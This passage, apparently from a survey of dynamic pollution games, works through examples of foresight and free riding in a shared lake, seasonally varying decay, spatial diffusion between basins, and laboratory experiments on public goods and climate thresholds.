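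At the base values, one such neighbour is enough to ruin the lake for a far-sighted country. The far-sighted country starts by emitting 0.49, cuts its emissions as the stock rises, and stops after about 25 years, when the stock reaches 11.7, while the other country continues to emit.

| | Stock the lake heads for | Country 1's payoff from a clean lake | Country 2's payoff from a clean lake |
|---|---|---|---|
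| Both ignore the damage | 25.0 | −29.2 | −29.2 |
| Only country 1 looks ahead | 12.5 | −9.87 | 0.27 |
| Both look ahead | 9.50 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

If country 2 starts to look ahead, it gains 0.52 and country 1 gains 10.66, so the country that can fix the problem has little to gain from doing so.

More foresight can raise total emissions for a while. Suppose damage is twice as high, at s = 0.02. While country 2 ignores the future, country 1 emits only 0.15 into a clean lake, because it knows the lake will soon be heavily polluted. When country 2 begins to look ahead, it cuts its emissions from 1 to 0.61 and country 1 raises its own to the same level, so the total rises from 1.15 to 1.23. The long-run stock still falls, from 12.5 to 6.5.

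(These figures allow for the fact that emissions can't go below zero. Benchekroun and Martín-Herrán use the ordinary linear rule and cut it off at zero. But a country that expects to hit that limit later should already emit less beforehand, and their version gives a small fall in the total at s = 0.02.)

They also find that a country can lose by acquiring foresight, because the far-sighted countries respond to its restraint by emitting more. In their example, ten of eleven countries look ahead, and k and r are both 0.1. With damage at the level they examine, s = 0.0071, the eleventh country gains from joining them only if the stock is already above 18.95. From a clean start it does slightly better by staying as it is, with a payoff of −18.43 against −18.48. (Their introduction has the effect of the stock the other way round.)

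Starting from exactly 18.95, the country loses at first, when it gives up production, and gains later, when the air or water is cleaner. Benchekroun and Martín-Herrán conclude that a loan might be enough to persuade it, since it could repay the loan from its later gains. In all their simulations the other countries gain too, so they could afford to lend the money.

This result also depends on the constraint that emissions cannot be negative. In the two-country lake with s = 0.02, the linear rule without that constraint would have country 1 pay to remove pollution while country 2 emitted at will, and country 2 would do best to stay short-sighted. With the constraint, country 2 does better by looking ahead, which gives it a payoff of −1.2, compared with −8.4 when it ignores the future.

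### Decay that changes with the season

Gromova and colleagues solve separate games for bad and good weather, each assuming that the weather lasts for the whole horizon. In *Sustainable cooperation on the hybrid pollution-control game with heterogeneous players* (Wu, Tur and Ye, 2025), the decay rate switches back and forth at known dates. The game has two far-sighted players and one that ignores the stock, and damage is linear. Because the shadow price depends on the coming seasons, it repeats the same cycle every year, and so do emissions. Wu and colleagues prove that the stock converges to a single repeating cycle from any starting level.

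The lake shows how much the seasons matter. Let k be 0.02 for half of each year and 0.14 for the other half, with c = 0.03. The shadow price satisfies

dq/dt = (r + k)q − c,

and the only solution that repeats every year moves between 0.246 and 0.254. It is lowest when the fast season is about to begin, because a tonne emitted then soon starts to clear. A ministry that used the average decay rate all year would charge 0.25 and never be wrong by more than 2%.

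The average rate works here because each tonne remains in the stock through many seasons of both kinds, although it failed when k was constant but unknown. A modeller can therefore usually average over variation that is fast compared with the pollutant's lifetime. When variation is slow, the price depends on the current regime: if each regime lasted 50 years, it would be 0.48 at the start of a slow-decay period and 0.17 at the start of a fast-decay one.

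Wu and colleagues use no field data, but they solve the game for every possible coalition. The short-sighted player emits its maximum when alone but cuts its emissions when it joins a coalition with either of the others, even though it suffers no damage. The stock is lowest when all three cooperate. Wu and colleagues then design a schedule of payments over the seasons, meant to keep all three in the agreement as time passes.

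### Pollution that spreads slowly

A single stock P implies that a tonne emitted at one end of the lake immediately harms both countries equally. de Frutos and Martín-Herrán, in *Spatial vs. Non-Spatial Transboundary Pollution Control*, drop this assumption and let pollution diffuse between regions at a finite speed. For two regions, they prove that the usual model is the limit of theirs as diffusion becomes infinitely fast. When diffusion is slower, regions that don't cooperate emit less than the usual model predicts.

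A lake with two basins shows the reason. Each country emits into its own basin and suffers only from the pollution there, and each year the basins exchange a share x of their contents:

dP₁/dt = E₁ − kP₁ + x(P₂ − P₁),

with the same equation for the second basin. If damage is c per unit in a country's own basin, a tonne does the country that emits it harm worth

(c/2)[1/(r + k) + 1/(r + k + 2x)].

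The harm to the neighbour is the same expression with a minus sign between the fractions. With c = 0.06, a fully mixed lake reproduces the earlier linear example, because half of every tonne ends up in each basin.

| Exchange between the basins | Harm to the emitter | Harm to the neighbour | Emissions per country without cooperation | With cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
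| 6% a year | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| Instant mixing | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

When a pollutant mixes slowly, more of the harm stays in the country that emitted it, so each country has more reason to limit its emissions. Cooperating countries emit the same amount in every row because they count all the harm wherever it falls. The usual single-stock model therefore overstates free riding for a pollutant that spreads slowly. Carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere within a few years and remains for much longer, so a single stock is a reasonable simplification for climate change.

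When the regions are unequal, space matters to a planner as well. Suppose damage is twice as high in basin 2. With instant mixing, it makes no difference where a tonne enters the water, and the planner lets each country emit 0.25. With an exchange of 6% a year, the planner allows 0.375 into the first basin and 0.125 into the second. De Frutos and Martín-Herrán find the same pattern in their model, where regions can also invest in cleaner technology.

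Location within a country also matters, because a factory next to the border sends more of its pollution abroad than one in the interior. In *A dynamic theory of spatial externalities*, Boucekkine, Fabbri and colleagues place several states around a circle, where pollution diffuses and can drift with a wind or current. Each state chooses production and clean-up at every point of its territory. In equilibrium, emissions net of clean-up rise towards the borders and jump where two states meet, and a wind makes the pattern lopsided.

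Governments seem to behave this way. Boucekkine and colleagues cite studies that find higher air and water pollution near state borders than in the interior, mostly in the United States but also in China and Brazil. A study of Brazilian rivers finds that pollution rises towards the border, with a break at the border, much as the model predicts. This is good evidence for the stock externality but provides little evidence about the strategic one, because a spatial pattern doesn't show how a government would react if the stock went up.

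### Behaviour in the laboratory

Experiments can test that reaction, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and observes every choice. Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016), in *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem*, had groups build up a durable public good over several periods. The groups built it too slowly and ended with too little, and they built less when members could withdraw what was already there. The theory of feedback equilibria predicts both results.

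But the groups provided more than the Markov-perfect equilibrium predicts, and some choices seemed to depend on what others had done earlier as well as on the current stock. If people treat a shared pollutant similarly, the linear feedback rule overstates how much they will emit. This inference is tentative because the subjects were accumulating something good, and people may treat a shared harm differently.

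Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested thresholds with 400 students in groups of ten. Members could announce proposals and pledges before deciding how much to contribute towards preventing a disaster. When members knew their group needed 150 units, most groups cooperated successfully. When the requirement could be anything from 100 to 200 units, cooperation collapsed. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did not have this effect.

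This supports the idea that a known threshold can substitute for a treaty, and suggests that the benefit disappears when scientists can't locate the threshold. The experiment is a weaker test of Diekert's cautious equilibrium, because his players learn from experience which levels are safe and can stay there, whereas the students contributed only once and had no accumulating stock to observe.
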